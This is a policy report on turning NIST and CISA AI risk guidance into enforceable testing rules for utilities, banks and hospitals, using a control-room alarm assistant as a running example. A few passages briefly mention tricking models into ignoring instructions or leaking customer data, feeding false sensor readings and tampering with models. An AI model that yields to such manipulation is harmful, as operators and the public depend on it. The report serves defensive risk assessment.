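# Turning general AI evaluation standards into rules for energy, water, finance and health

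## Which agencies oversee critical infrastructure, and what an AI evaluation tests

Critical infrastructure is the US government's term for the systems the country cannot do without, such as the power grid, drinking water, banks and hospitals. Private companies own most of it. Many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI), including large language models, which produce text in answer to written requests and which a small number of technology companies train and sell. Federal agencies have general guidance on how to test such models, written for every industry at once, and someone has to work out what it means for a water plant or a bank. The work is difficult partly because the agency that coordinates security in a sector often cannot give orders there, and partly because the company that uses a model rarely controls it. (Since an executive order of September 2026 some federal documents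 write "SI", for "super intelligence", where they used to write AI, with the legal definition unchanged, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).)

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher this time. When a model fails at a bank, they write, someone might get an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. This understates the risk at banks a little, since a model that wrongly froze payments at a large bank would do far more harm than a stray alert. Still, the same error can be trivial in one setting and dangerous in another, which is why general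 guidance has to be adapted to each sector.

### Sectors, lead agencies and regulators

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a law that defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Presidential directives divide this infrastructure into 16 sectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), they include energy, water and wastewater, financial services, and health care and public health. The other 12 are communications, information technology, transportation, nuclear power, dams, chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defense industrial base, food and agriculture, emergency services, government facilities and commercial facilities.

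Each sector has at least one lead federal agency, its sector risk management agency (SRMA). *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, covers nine of them: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the General Services Administration and seven cabinet departments (Treasury, Energy, Health and Human Services, Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture and Transportation). The Department of Energy leads for energy, the EPA for water, the Treasury for finance, and Health and Human Services for health. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads eight other sectors and co-leads two more. It does much of this through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also coordinates the other SRMAs.

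A sector risk management agency (SRMA) assesses risks in its sector, shares information about threats, helps companies prepare for emergencies and recommends security measures. The role does not give it the power to require those measures, so companies take part voluntarily. Officials for 11 of the 16 sectors told GAO that voluntary participation was a problem, for example because it made it harder to learn what was happening in the sector. Officials also complained of having little or no money set aside for the job. Only the EPA had procedures for tracking whether its work as an SRMA was effective.

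The partnership has since loosened. In March 2025 DHS abolished the legal framework that had let agencies and companies discuss weaknesses in confidence since 2006. The department was finalizing a replacement by early 2026, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. A March 2025 executive order also called on state and local governments to take over more of the responsibility for preparedness.

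A sector regulator, unlike an SRMA, has legal power to bind or examine firms. In finance, the Treasury is the SRMA. It brings banks together, runs exercises that simulate security incidents and publishes advice. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) inspect banks' books and computer models. The OCC is formally a bureau of the Treasury but supervises banks independently. If a bank ignores the Treasury's advice on testing AI, the Treasury can do little about it as SRMA, but examiners who find the same weakness have considerable power to act.

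Some SRMAs are also regulators. The EPA enforces drinking-water law, and Health and Human Services includes the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* describes SRMAs as "non-regulatory agencies", which is accurate for the role but not for every agency that holds it. Agencies that do both typically keep the two roles separate.

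### Guidance, supervisory expectations and binding rules

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance, which firms can ignore without penalty. CISA wrote it with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

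A binding rule is a legal requirement with a penalty for breaking it. Supervisory expectations fall between guidance and binding rules, and they matter most in banking. They are a supervisor's published views of sound practice. They do not have the force of law, but the supervisor's examiners have them in mind when they visit, and can criticize a bank whose practice looks unsafe and press for changes. Because a bank's managers know the examiners will return, they tend to treat an expectation almost as an order.

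Voluntary guidance can become binding. For years, the Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipeline companies but preferred to work with them on voluntary standards. After a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week in 2021, the agency issued directives that required pipeline companies to report cybersecurity incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and submit the results of risk assessments. States can also make federal advice binding. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory list of critical workers, and some states wrote it into their own rules on which workplaces could stay open, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anyone who drafts voluntary guidance on AI therefore has some reason to word it as though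 a regulator might one day enforce it.

### From developer to operator

A general-purpose model is an AI model that its maker builds for many uses and sells or releases for others to build on. Large language models are the main example. They can draft a letter, write software or explain an alarm, and their makers cannot foresee everything that customers will do with them. By contrast, the maker of a model that only predicts when one type of generator will break down can test it on that job.

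Such a model usually reaches critical infrastructure through a chain of firms. The developer trains the model, a vendor builds a product on it, and the operator uses the product. Here, "operator" means the utility, bank or hospital, and "control-room operator" means the employee who works at the screens. The chain can be shorter, as when a large bank builds its own tools directly on a developer's model. It can also be longer, as when another company installs the product or runs it for the operator.

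Operators may acquire AI without seeking it. CISA and its partners report that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that some of these need an internet connection to work. They advise operators to use contracts that require suppliers to explain the AI features, identify where the underlying models run, and let operators switch features off. They also want suppliers to warn customers if there are signs that the AI can give improper advice. These measures are sensible, but operators' need to bargain for them suggests that they know little about the models by default.

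AI developers had no critical infrastructure sector of their own in August 2026, when the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI to the existing 16 sectors, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, quotes Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, who expects the most advanced models to count as critical infrastructure one day. Hayden thinks this could happen through a new sector or an existing one, such as information technology, and predicts that agencies will fight over which of them leads.

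### Testing the model and testing the system

Suppose an electric utility buys an AI assistant for its control room from a vendor that built it on a developer's general-purpose model. On a quiet night, the control-room operator sees a few alarms an hour. In a bad storm, several hundred may arrive within minutes, most of them knock-on effects of two or three real faults. The assistant reads the alarms and the utility's written procedures, then tells the control-room operator which alarm to deal with first and what to check, but it cannot open or close a circuit breaker itself.

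Using a language model to advise control-room operators is somewhat ahead of common practice. According to CISA and its partners, utilities and factories typically run predictive models, trained on sensor data, close to the equipment and keep language models in the business offices. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology settings, because they can invent plausible but false information. An assistant that only gives advice formally complies with this guidance. But an operator who faces 300 alarms and one clear recommendation may simply follow the recommendation, in which case the model has in effect made the decision.

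There are two ways to test this assistant. A model-level evaluation tests the language model itself, apart from any one use. The developer or an outside laboratory might ask it a thousand questions about power engineering, count how often it makes things up, and try to trick it into ignoring its instructions. The scores describe the model, so a hospital that uses the same version could cite them just as the utility could.

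A system-level evaluation tests the model together with its instructions, tools, data, users and setting. The utility could replay the alarms from last winter's worst storm in its training simulator, with some of its own staff using the assistant and others working without it, and measure how long each group took to find the real fault. It could also give the assistant's users some deliberately bad advice to see how often they act on it. The results would hold for this control room but might not carry over to a neighboring utility.

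A model's accuracy in its developer's tests does not establish whether it is safe to use at a utility. Suppose a model gets 98% of alarms right in those tests. At that rate, it would make about eight mistakes in a storm with 400 alarms. If all eight concern minor alarms, nobody is worse off. If one pushes an overheating transformer to the bottom of the list, the outcome depends on whether the control-room operator notices, which in turn depends on training, tiredness and the layout of the screen. The model may also be less accurate in use, since the developer's test questions were probably tidier than a utility's decades-old alarm codes. Conversely, a mediocre model might be safe if the vendor restricts it to quoting approved procedures and the staff check what it quotes.

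Many of the dangers that CISA and its partners list for AI in OT would show up only in a test of the second kind. False alarms distract staff and can cause further errors. People who rely on the AI miss the problems it misses, and they gradually forget how to run the plant without it. An accurate answer is useless if it arrives too late. Language models' outputs are also usually partly random, so the same alarms can produce different advice on different days, and a single successful run in the simulator is weak evidence that the system is reliable.

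Model scores and simulator results also go out of date for different reasons. When the vendor switches to a new version of the model, the utility needs fresh evidence of both kinds. When the utility rewrites its procedures or changes an alarm threshold, the model's scores remain valid, but the simulator results may no longer apply.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal body behind much of the general guidance, including a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It calls all such checks testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). The web page for NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* lists TEVV first among the program's areas of work. Because the term covers so many kinds of checks, a firm can truthfully report that its AI "has been through TEVV" even if nobody has tried it in a control room.

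The criteria that matter to an operator are mostly about the whole system, not the model alone. In a hypothetical example from CISA and its partners, a company wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to raise the equipment's overall effectiveness by 10%. It also requires that false alarms be rare. A model's score alone could not show whether a product meets any of these criteria. An auditor could not check the false-alarm requirement in any case, because "rare" has no number attached.

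The utility with the alarm assistant would therefore struggle to show a regulator that its control room is safe. The evidence it can most easily get comes from the developer and describes the model, while the regulator's rules govern how the utility uses the model: what the assistant may advise on, who checks the advice, and what happens when it is wrong. To use that evidence to show compliance, someone has to know both how the model behaves and how the control room works, but the developer has never seen the control room and the utility cannot look inside the model.

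## What the general standards say and what they leave open

The main general standard for AI risk in the United States is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write it for organizations of every size and in every sector. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It also says a trustworthy AI system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair.

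### The four functions of the AI RMF

The core of the framework, which NIST also publishes separately as *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organization should achieve. NIST stresses that the subcategories are not a checklist, and organizations can choose the ones that suit them.

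The govern function applies to the whole organization. It covers written policies, staff training, an inventory of AI systems, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk. Two of its subcategories deal with suppliers, and one of these calls for contingency plans in case another company's high-risk AI system fails. For the electric utility with the alarm assistant, this would mean a plan for running the control room when the vendor's service is down.

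Under the map function, the organization describes the system and its setting before testing anything. It records the system's purpose, its intended users, the limits of its knowledge, how people will oversee it, and how likely and how severe each possible harm is. The organization also records its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is willing to bear to achieve its aims. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to use AI for the job.

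The measure function contains the testing, in 22 subcategories. Four of them are especially relevant to infrastructure:

| Subcategory | NIST's wording, in part | What the operator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.3 | Performance is "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | Which conditions, how similar, and how good the performance must be |
| Measure 2.5 | The system "is demonstrated to be valid and reliable" | For which tasks, over what period, and with how many failures |
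| Measure 2.6 | "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance" | What the risk tolerance is |
| Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience "are evaluated and documented" | What to do about a bad result |

A bank could satisfy the literal wording of Measure 2.7 by testing its chatbot, finding that anyone can trick it into revealing customers' data, and filing the result. The manage function should address this problem. In that function, the organization decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead, ranks the risks it has found, and responds to the worst ones. It also monitors models from outside suppliers and makes sure that someone can switch off a system that does not work as intended.

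None of the 72 subcategories in NIST's framework contains a number that a system has to reach, and most leave out who should do the work. For example, NIST wrote that the AI system "is evaluated regularly for safety risks" but did not specify whether the developer, the vendor or the operator should evaluate it. Elsewhere, NIST calls deciding whether AI is the right tool "the joint responsibility of all AI actors". With three or more firms in the chain, a joint responsibility can easily go unfulfilled.

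### Why NIST set no pass marks

NIST deliberately set no pass marks. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. NIST says organizations should follow their sector's existing rules on acceptable risk, or define a reasonable tolerance themselves if there are none.

Letting each organization set its own risk tolerance is sensible for a document that covers both hospitals and advertising agencies, because any single limit would be too strict for some users and far too loose for others. But it means that following the framework is little evidence of safety. Suppose one utility tolerates one missed critical alarm in a thousand and another tolerates one in twenty. If both write down their tolerance, test against it and keep records, they have followed the AI RMF equally well. The second utility may also have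 picked its figure because its product could do no better.

NIST acknowledges that AI risk is hard to measure. Experts do not agree on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. Laboratory results may not match what happens in use. A developer may use different metrics from the operator's, or may not disclose its metrics. An AI system that takes over part of a person's job needs a human baseline for comparison, which is difficult to establish because people and machines do the work differently. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the question of how much risk to tolerate remains unresolved.

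The closest thing to a stop rule is NIST's passage on unacceptable risks. If a system is already causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, NIST advises organizations to safely stop building and using it until they can control the danger. But a grid operator always faces some risk of catastrophe, however small, and NIST does not say how large the risk must be before this advice applies.

One piece of NIST's general advice fits infrastructure rather badly. NIST suggests that systems may deserve lower initial priority if they interact only with other computers and learn from data that is not sensitive, such as measurements of the physical environment. A program that adjusts grid voltages from sensor readings matches this description, so a utility that relied on this advice alone would examine its customer-service chatbot before that program. NIST adds that these lower-priority systems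 can still affect safety, and elsewhere it gives top priority to risks of serious injury or death.

### The generative AI profile and the revision

NIST makes the framework more specific through profiles, which are versions adapted to one setting, application or technology. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is the profile for models that produce text, images or other content. Because it covers a technology, it applies across all sectors.

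The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, then suggests actions under many of the framework's subcategories. Several of the risks matter a great deal in a control room. One is confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a model presents confidently. Another is "human-AI configuration", which includes automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine. A third, "value chain and component integration", covers parts from other suppliers that a user cannot trace or inspect. Other risks, such as obscene images and copyright infringement, have little to do with running a power grid.

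The suggested actions are more concrete than the framework. Under Measure 2.5, for instance, NIST advises organizations not to extrapolate a system's performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", and to verify the sources that a model cites. Both would help a utility that had seen only a vendor's demonstration. But none of the 17 actions under Measures 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6 includes a numerical limit. One of them is to re-evaluate a modified model's safety features when the risk "exceeds organizational risk tolerance", and the organization has to set the number for that tolerance itself.

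An operator could not carry out some of these actions. Under Measure 2.6, NIST suggests checking the training data for bias, privacy violations and dangerous information, but it notes in the same document that most developers do not disclose their specific data sources. A utility that rents a model over the internet therefore has no training data to check. Many other actions concern content provenance, meaning ways to trace where digital content came from. This was one of four topics that NIST's public working group focused on, along with governance, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. Tracing provenance is useful against faked images but does little for alarms.

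NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* states that version 1.0 of the framework "is being revised", but gives no date or list of changes. NIST had originally promised a review with formal outside input by 2028.

NIST has been drafting guidance on how to test AI systems. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the most advanced models for the government, took comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that a computer can mark. In it, the center writes that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft that was open for comment until October 6, 2026, presents a four-stage method for organizations to build their own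 assessments. An organization starts from its objectives and puts the system through a series of "events", which produce data on the qualities it cares about. NIST also plans to propose a general TEVV standard to a standards body, and lists that document as a draft outline.

A utility could use the TEVV-Athlon method to design its simulator test, which would be better than designing one from scratch. The test would still produce a measurement without a pass mark, because the organization that runs it sets the objectives.

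### The planned critical infrastructure profile

On April 7, 2026, NIST announced that it would write a profile for critical infrastructure. In *Concept Note*, a short outline of the project, Sheh and Stanley (2026) write that the profile should point operators to specific risk management practices and help them tell developers and suppliers what they require in terms those firms can act on. The second purpose matters because small operators often do not know what to ask for.

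Sheh and Stanley give eight examples of AI systems that infrastructure might use, each with features that would make it more trustworthy:

- agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, within tested limits
- plant monitoring that resists deliberately misleading input and detects when conditions move outside the range in which someone has verified it
- "deterministic diagnostic assistants" that give traceable reasons for their recommendations, backed by a list of the AI components inside them
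- systems that combine physics, logic and machine learning to predict whether a system will stay stable, with performance guarantees that others can verify
- robots and vehicles with backup safety systems
- simulated copies of data centers that help keep them running in an emergency without overloading local utilities
- optimization systems that lose performance gradually under bad conditions and alert their human supervisors
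- compliance monitoring that keeps a person involved

The alarm assistant comes closest to the diagnostic assistant. Several of the other examples need not contain a language model at all.

The demands are stricter than those in the AI RMF. Sheh and Stanley write that infrastructure needs deterministic behavior (the same input always gives the same output), explainability, graceful degradation (performance declines gradually instead of collapsing) and fail-safe operation (a failure leaves the system in a safe state). They call for rigorous TEVV, robustness against attackers throughout a system's life, and more visibility into the AI supply chain. They also want the profile to account for old equipment, widely separated sites and limited resources, conditions that many water utilities face.

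Most of the remaining text is a request for help. NIST asks about current and emerging uses of AI, governance problems specific to infrastructure, and existing policies that must be reinterpreted before they make sense for AI. It also asks about sources of confusion and contradiction, other standards it should match, and gaps in practical guidance. NIST's *Concept Note* web page invites people from all sectors and from suppliers to join a mailing list and a discussion channel. These questions are reasonable, but they show that the work was at an early stage. NIST still needed to learn how operators use AI and was some way from telling them how to test it.

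NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. Its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still linked to the project as a concept note after an update on September 30, 2026, and the concept note gives no target date for a draft. NIST did open a related document for comment from September 21 to November 30, a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The revision covers more types of infrastructure, including water and wastewater, but its subject is the security of industrial computers in general.

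The delay matters because operators are buying AI now. Pendleton and colleagues warn that once models have changed further and operators have built them into critical systems, reversing course or fixing problems will be difficult and prohibitively costly. Any contract a utility signs in the meantime will lack requirements drawn from the profile and may last for years.

### Deterministic behavior and language models

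The demand for deterministic behavior is hard for language models to meet. A model calculates how probable each possible next word (or fragment of a word) is. The software around it then usually draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Engineers can turn off the random draw so that the software always takes the most probable word. This removes most of the variation but often not all of it, because tiny rounding differences on a busy shared server can change which word ranks first when two are almost equally probable. A utility that rents the model may also have no access to this setting.

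Repeatability would not be enough to make a model's advice predictable or correct. A protective relay trips when the current passes a set value, so an engineer can predict what it will do at any current. A language model without randomness gives the same answer to the same text, but a small change in the text, such as two alarms in a different order, may produce different advice. Nobody can work out beforehand which small changes will matter. The model could also give the same wrong answer every time.

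With graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, the difficulty is knowing when something has gone wrong. If the alarm assistant stops responding, the screen can return to the plain list of alarms, which is a safe state. But if the assistant confabulates, its text looks as fluent as a correct answer, so nothing triggers the fallback.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by putting deterministic components around the model. Sheh and Stanley's example of robots and vehicles includes "deterministic fail-safe controllers", conventional programs that can keep the machine within limits whatever the AI does. In the control room, such a program could block any recommendation that does not match an approved procedure word for word, and show the plain alarm list if no acceptable answer arrives within a few seconds. But it could confirm only that a procedure exists, not that it suits the current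 fault, which is the judgment the utility bought the assistant to make.

The NIST concept note can be read as applying "deterministic" either to the model or to the whole system. If NIST means the model, the profile would rule out most uses of language models in operations, in line with the doubts of CISA and its partners about using them for safety decisions. If it means the whole system, vendors could comply by adding a fairly simple checking program, and the requirement would be weaker than it seems.

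Updates create a similar tension. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal mathematics, to AI. The agency presented the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. That model may well be right for security, but a utility that updates its assistant every week must either repeat its simulator tests every week or rely on results for a version it no longer uses.

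### From a subcategory to a rule

A requirement that a regulator could enforce has to settle several matters that NIST's subcategories leave partly or wholly open. Someone has to:

1. choose the uses covered
2. name the harm to prevent
3. choose a measure of that harm
4. set a threshold
5. assign the duty to a particular firm
6. say what evidence counts
7. provide for enforcement

The financial sector has already done some of this, with a framework of 230 control objectives built on the AI RMF. The example below applies Measure 2.6 to the alarm assistant to show what the work would involve in other sectors. Under that measure, the system should be safe, stay within the risk tolerance and fail safely. The figures are invented.

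The rule might cover software that ranks alarms for control-room staff and suggests what to check first. It would leave out office chatbots, which can do less damage, and anything that can open a circuit breaker, which needs stricter treatment. This boundary is hard to draw because products change. If the vendor later adds a feature that drafts switching instructions, perhaps in a routine software update, the product will have moved outside the use that the utility tested.

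"Safe" then has to be defined by the particular harm to be avoided. For this assistant, the main harm is that staff deal with a minor alarm while a critical one waits. A critical alarm could be one where ten minutes of inaction might damage equipment or cut off customers. Ranking two minor alarms in the wrong order would not count as this harm.

The natural measure is the share of critical alarms that staff miss in simulated storms, with and without the assistant. Suppose the utility replays 40 storms with five critical alarms each, and staff without the assistant miss six of the 200, or 3%. That 3% is the human baseline that NIST says is difficult to establish. Some storms should include alarm codes that are new to the assistant, because Measure 2.6 mentions operation beyond the system's knowledge limits. In others, the testers should cut the connection to the model to see whether the fallback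 works.

Someone now has to set the limit on missed critical alarms. If the utility has ten bad storms a year, it faces about 50 of these alarms. A limit of 3% would allow three misses every two years, and a limit of 1% would allow one. Many of these misses would do no harm, since protective equipment acts automatically, but a few might black out a town. Testing cannot show which limit is right, because that depends on what a blackout costs, what a better assistant costs, and who bears each cost.

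A regulator could avoid deciding how safe is safe enough by requiring only that staff do no worse with the assistant than without it, but average results would not show whether many utilities fail at once. Without AI, staff in different control rooms tend to make different mistakes on different nights. If 50 utilities use the same model, one unusual storm could lead them all to make the same mistake. A test at one utility could not detect this danger of correlated failures, which NIST describes as "algorithmic monocultures" in its generative AI profile.

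Each duty has to fall on a firm that can carry it out. Only the utility can run the simulator test with its own staff, and only the vendor can build the fallback screen and keep an old version of the product available while the utility tests a new one. The developer has to announce changes to the model, or the vendor may not know about a new version. A rule that put all three duties on the utility would be simpler, but it would work only if the utility had enough bargaining power to pass the other two duties on to the vendor and developer by contract.

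Acceptable evidence would include the recorded storms, the software versions, the results for each shift and the date. Measure 1.3 of the AI RMF is useful here because it calls for assessors who are independent or at least did not build the system. A developer's benchmark scores could help the utility choose a product, but they would not count toward the 1%. The number of simulated storms needed is a statistical question, and 40 may be too few to tell 1% from 3% with much confidence.

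Finally, someone must ask to see the evidence and be able to act if it is missing or bad. The most obvious penalty would be to make the utility switch off the assistant until it passes. NIST cannot impose this penalty, and neither can an SRMA acting in that role.

With all of this settled, Measure 2.6 might become something like the following:

> The utility shall test alarm-ranking software in simulated storms before control-room staff use it, and again after any change to the model or the alarm procedures. In these tests, staff using the software shall miss no more than 1% of critical alarms, and no more than they miss without it. If the software stops responding, the display shall return to the plain alarm list within ten seconds. An assessor independent of the vendor shall sign the results. The utility shall not use software that fails to meet these requirements.

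This is much narrower than NIST's sentence, and an auditor could check it in an afternoon. It is also expensive. A large utility has a training simulator and staff to spare for tests, but a rural cooperative may have neither. Pooled testing would reduce the cost, but the results would be less informative about any one control room.

AI changes every few months, so rules this precise may not keep up. That is a strong reason not to write a model's benchmark score into a regulation, because a score that is demanding in spring may be trivial by autumn. It is a weaker objection to a limit on missed alarms, because ten minutes of inaction can damage a transformer whichever model the utility uses. The 1% limit could therefore stay the same while the products improve. The list of uses covered would go out of date much faster, particularly once vendors start to sell assistants that act on alarms themselves.

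## The first sector risk assessments and why they fell short

Before anyone can write a rule like the one on missed alarms, someone has to find out how a sector uses AI, what could go wrong and which problems matter most. In October 2023, President Biden gave this job to the sector risk management agencies (SRMAs) in Executive Order 14110. Each agency had to assess how AI could make its sector more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and suggest ways to reduce the danger. The agencies had 90 days, until January 29, 2024, and were supposed to report again every year. CISA was to coordinate the work and look for risks that several sectors shared.

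The nine agencies delivered 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure, which is officially part of the government facilities sector. The Government Accountability Office audited all of them and published the results that December in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). None of the 17 contained everything a basic risk assessment should.

### What CISA asked for and what GAO found

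CISA held a workshop for the agencies in early November 2023. In December, when at least a month of the 90 days had passed, it sent them a template to fill in and a guide to three categories of risk. The first is attacks using AI, such as messages that trick employees into revealing sensitive information. The second is attacks on AI systems, which manipulate a system into doing something harmful. The third is failures in design and implementation, which are malfunctions that happen without an attacker.

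The template had sections for the agency's method, the sector's uses of AI and their risks, and possible measures to reduce those risks. CISA did not ask the agencies to estimate how likely each risk was, rate its overall level, or match each measure to the risk it was meant to reduce.

GAO drew up a list of six activities from federal policies and guidance, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and had experts, including some at DHS, review it. It then graded each sector risk assessment on each activity.

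| Activity | Fully addressed (of 17) | The other assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identified potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and harm | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identified mitigations | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Matched mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

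Most agencies described threats, vulnerabilities and possible harms. Only one estimated likelihood, and it must have left out something else, because GAO found that no agency had fully identified its risks. The agencies proposed mostly reasonable mitigations, such as testing AI systems before use, keeping backup systems and installing a kill switch, but they seldom connected them to particular risks. One agency wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but named none.

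GAO graded whether each element was present, not how good it was. An agency that guessed at likelihoods would have scored better than one that said it didn't know them. GAO also withheld the sectors' names because the assessments might contain sensitive information, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, finance did better than water.

Even the perfect score for identifying uses may be too high. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed what agencies had published about AI in finance, energy and water. Many of the reported uses lacked details that a risk assessment needs, such as the type of model and whether an organization was relying on it or only testing it in a laboratory. The full assessments may have been more specific than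 the public documents. If not, an entry such as "AI helps to monitor equipment" would have counted as an identified use, although it could describe a 20-year-old statistical program or a language model.

### Why mitigations need a level of risk

Suppose an electric utility has identified three AI risks and can afford to deal with one of them this year. The figures are invented.

| Risk | Harm if it happens | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
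|---|---|---|---|
| A forecasting model underestimates demand, and the utility has to buy expensive power at short notice | $100,000 | 90% | $90,000 |
| The alarm assistant puts a critical alarm at the bottom of the list, and a transformer burns out | $10 million | 2% | $200,000 |
| Criminals use AI-written emails to steal passwords and lock the billing system | $2 million | 30% | $600,000 |

Multiplying harm by chance puts the emails first, although the alarm assistant could do the most harm and the forecasting model is the most likely to cause harm. Suppose each risk has a mitigation that costs $150,000 a year and halves the chance. Better protection against the emails would reduce expected losses by $300,000 a year, compared with $100,000 for extra simulator tests and $45,000 for a better forecasting model, so only the email protection would pay for itself. Without a level of risk for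 each, the utility would have three sensible suggestions and no way to rank them, which is roughly what the SRMAs gave their sectors in 2024.

Nobody knows whether the chance of losing the transformer is 2%, but the utility can manage with much less precision. The transformer becomes the bigger expected loss only if its chance is above 6% a year, so the engineers need only judge whether it is above or below 6%. The utility might also have good reasons to depart from the ranking. A burned-out transformer could black out a neighborhood where people depend on medical equipment at home, and the $10 million figure may not reflect that. Once the figures are on paper, a regulator or a colleague can at least see what the disagreement is about.

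### The energy assessment

The Department of Energy published a summary of its assessment in April 2024. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), its cybersecurity office worked on the assessment with energy companies and other partners, supported by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The department called the result an interim assessment. It describes ten broad groups of applications and four categories of risk. Applied to the alarm assistant, these categories might look like this:

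- **Unintentional failures:** the assistant misreads an alarm code that it has not seen before.
- **Adversarial attacks against AI:** an intruder sends false sensor readings so that the assistant ranks the wrong alarm first.
- **Hostile applications of AI:** an attacker uses a different model to find weak points in the utility's network.
- **Compromise of the AI software supply chain:** someone tampers with the model before the vendor delivers the product.

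Three of the categories closely match those in CISA's guide. The department added the supply chain, which was useful because preventing tampering depends largely on the vendor and the developer.

The categories group risks by source and don't show how large each risk is. An error that wastes a minute of an employee's time counts as an unintentional failure, and so does one that blacks out a city. GAO did not name sectors, but it found that none of the 17 assessments fully evaluated the level of risk, so the energy assessment didn't either.

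The summary is also vague about the technology. As Crichton and colleagues point out, the department discussed AI that could help control energy infrastructure without specifying whether it meant generative AI or older kinds. A utility would need very different tests for the two. It can check a demand-forecasting program's output against last year's demand, but a language model can fail in ways that nobody thought to test.

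The department concluded that the energy sector needed regularly updated best-practice guidance. It planned to hold listening sessions that summer and issue an updated assessment by the end of 2024. Three months after the deadline, the most concrete result for the sector was a well-organized list of dangers and plans for further work. That was a reasonable start for an interim assessment, but a utility could not have used it to decide whether an AI product was safe enough to buy.

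### How operators saw the guidance

CISA analyzed the 17 assessments together, and DHS used the analysis to write safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators, which it issued in April 2024. Biden's order had called for these guidelines and told DHS to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework as appropriate. DHS sorted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI into ten categories, including forecasting, event detection and customer service. It also reported that sectors had mostly adopted AI for tasks already partly automated. Although the SRMAs had gathered information sector by sector, the main public product was another document covering all sectors at once.

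General guidance was already a problem for operators. In June 2024 CSET held a workshop for people from five sectors (communications, information technology, water, energy and finance), federal officials, academics and others from industry, so the views that Crichton and colleagues report are not purely those of operators. Microsoft paid for the workshop and one of its employees coauthored the report, which is a reason for some caution about the report's recommendations for wider adoption of AI. The complaints about guidance are more credible, since Microsoft has no obvious interest in inventing them.

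Participants complained mainly of too much guidance and no order of priority. NIST alone has separate frameworks for AI, cybersecurity and privacy, and the International Organization for Standardization has its own standards. Together, the recommended practices burdened even well-funded organizations. This complaint follows fairly directly from the gap that GAO found, because an agency that has not worked out which risks are largest cannot tell a small utility which five of a hundred recommendations to carry out first.

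The frameworks also fit together badly. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks each have a function for protective measures, but its AI framework does not. Companies can borrow protections from the cybersecurity framework, although some weaknesses of AI systems have no close equivalent there. Participants were often unsure whether a problem was an AI risk or a cybersecurity risk, and the answer could determine which executive had to deal with it. One participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives passed to each other.

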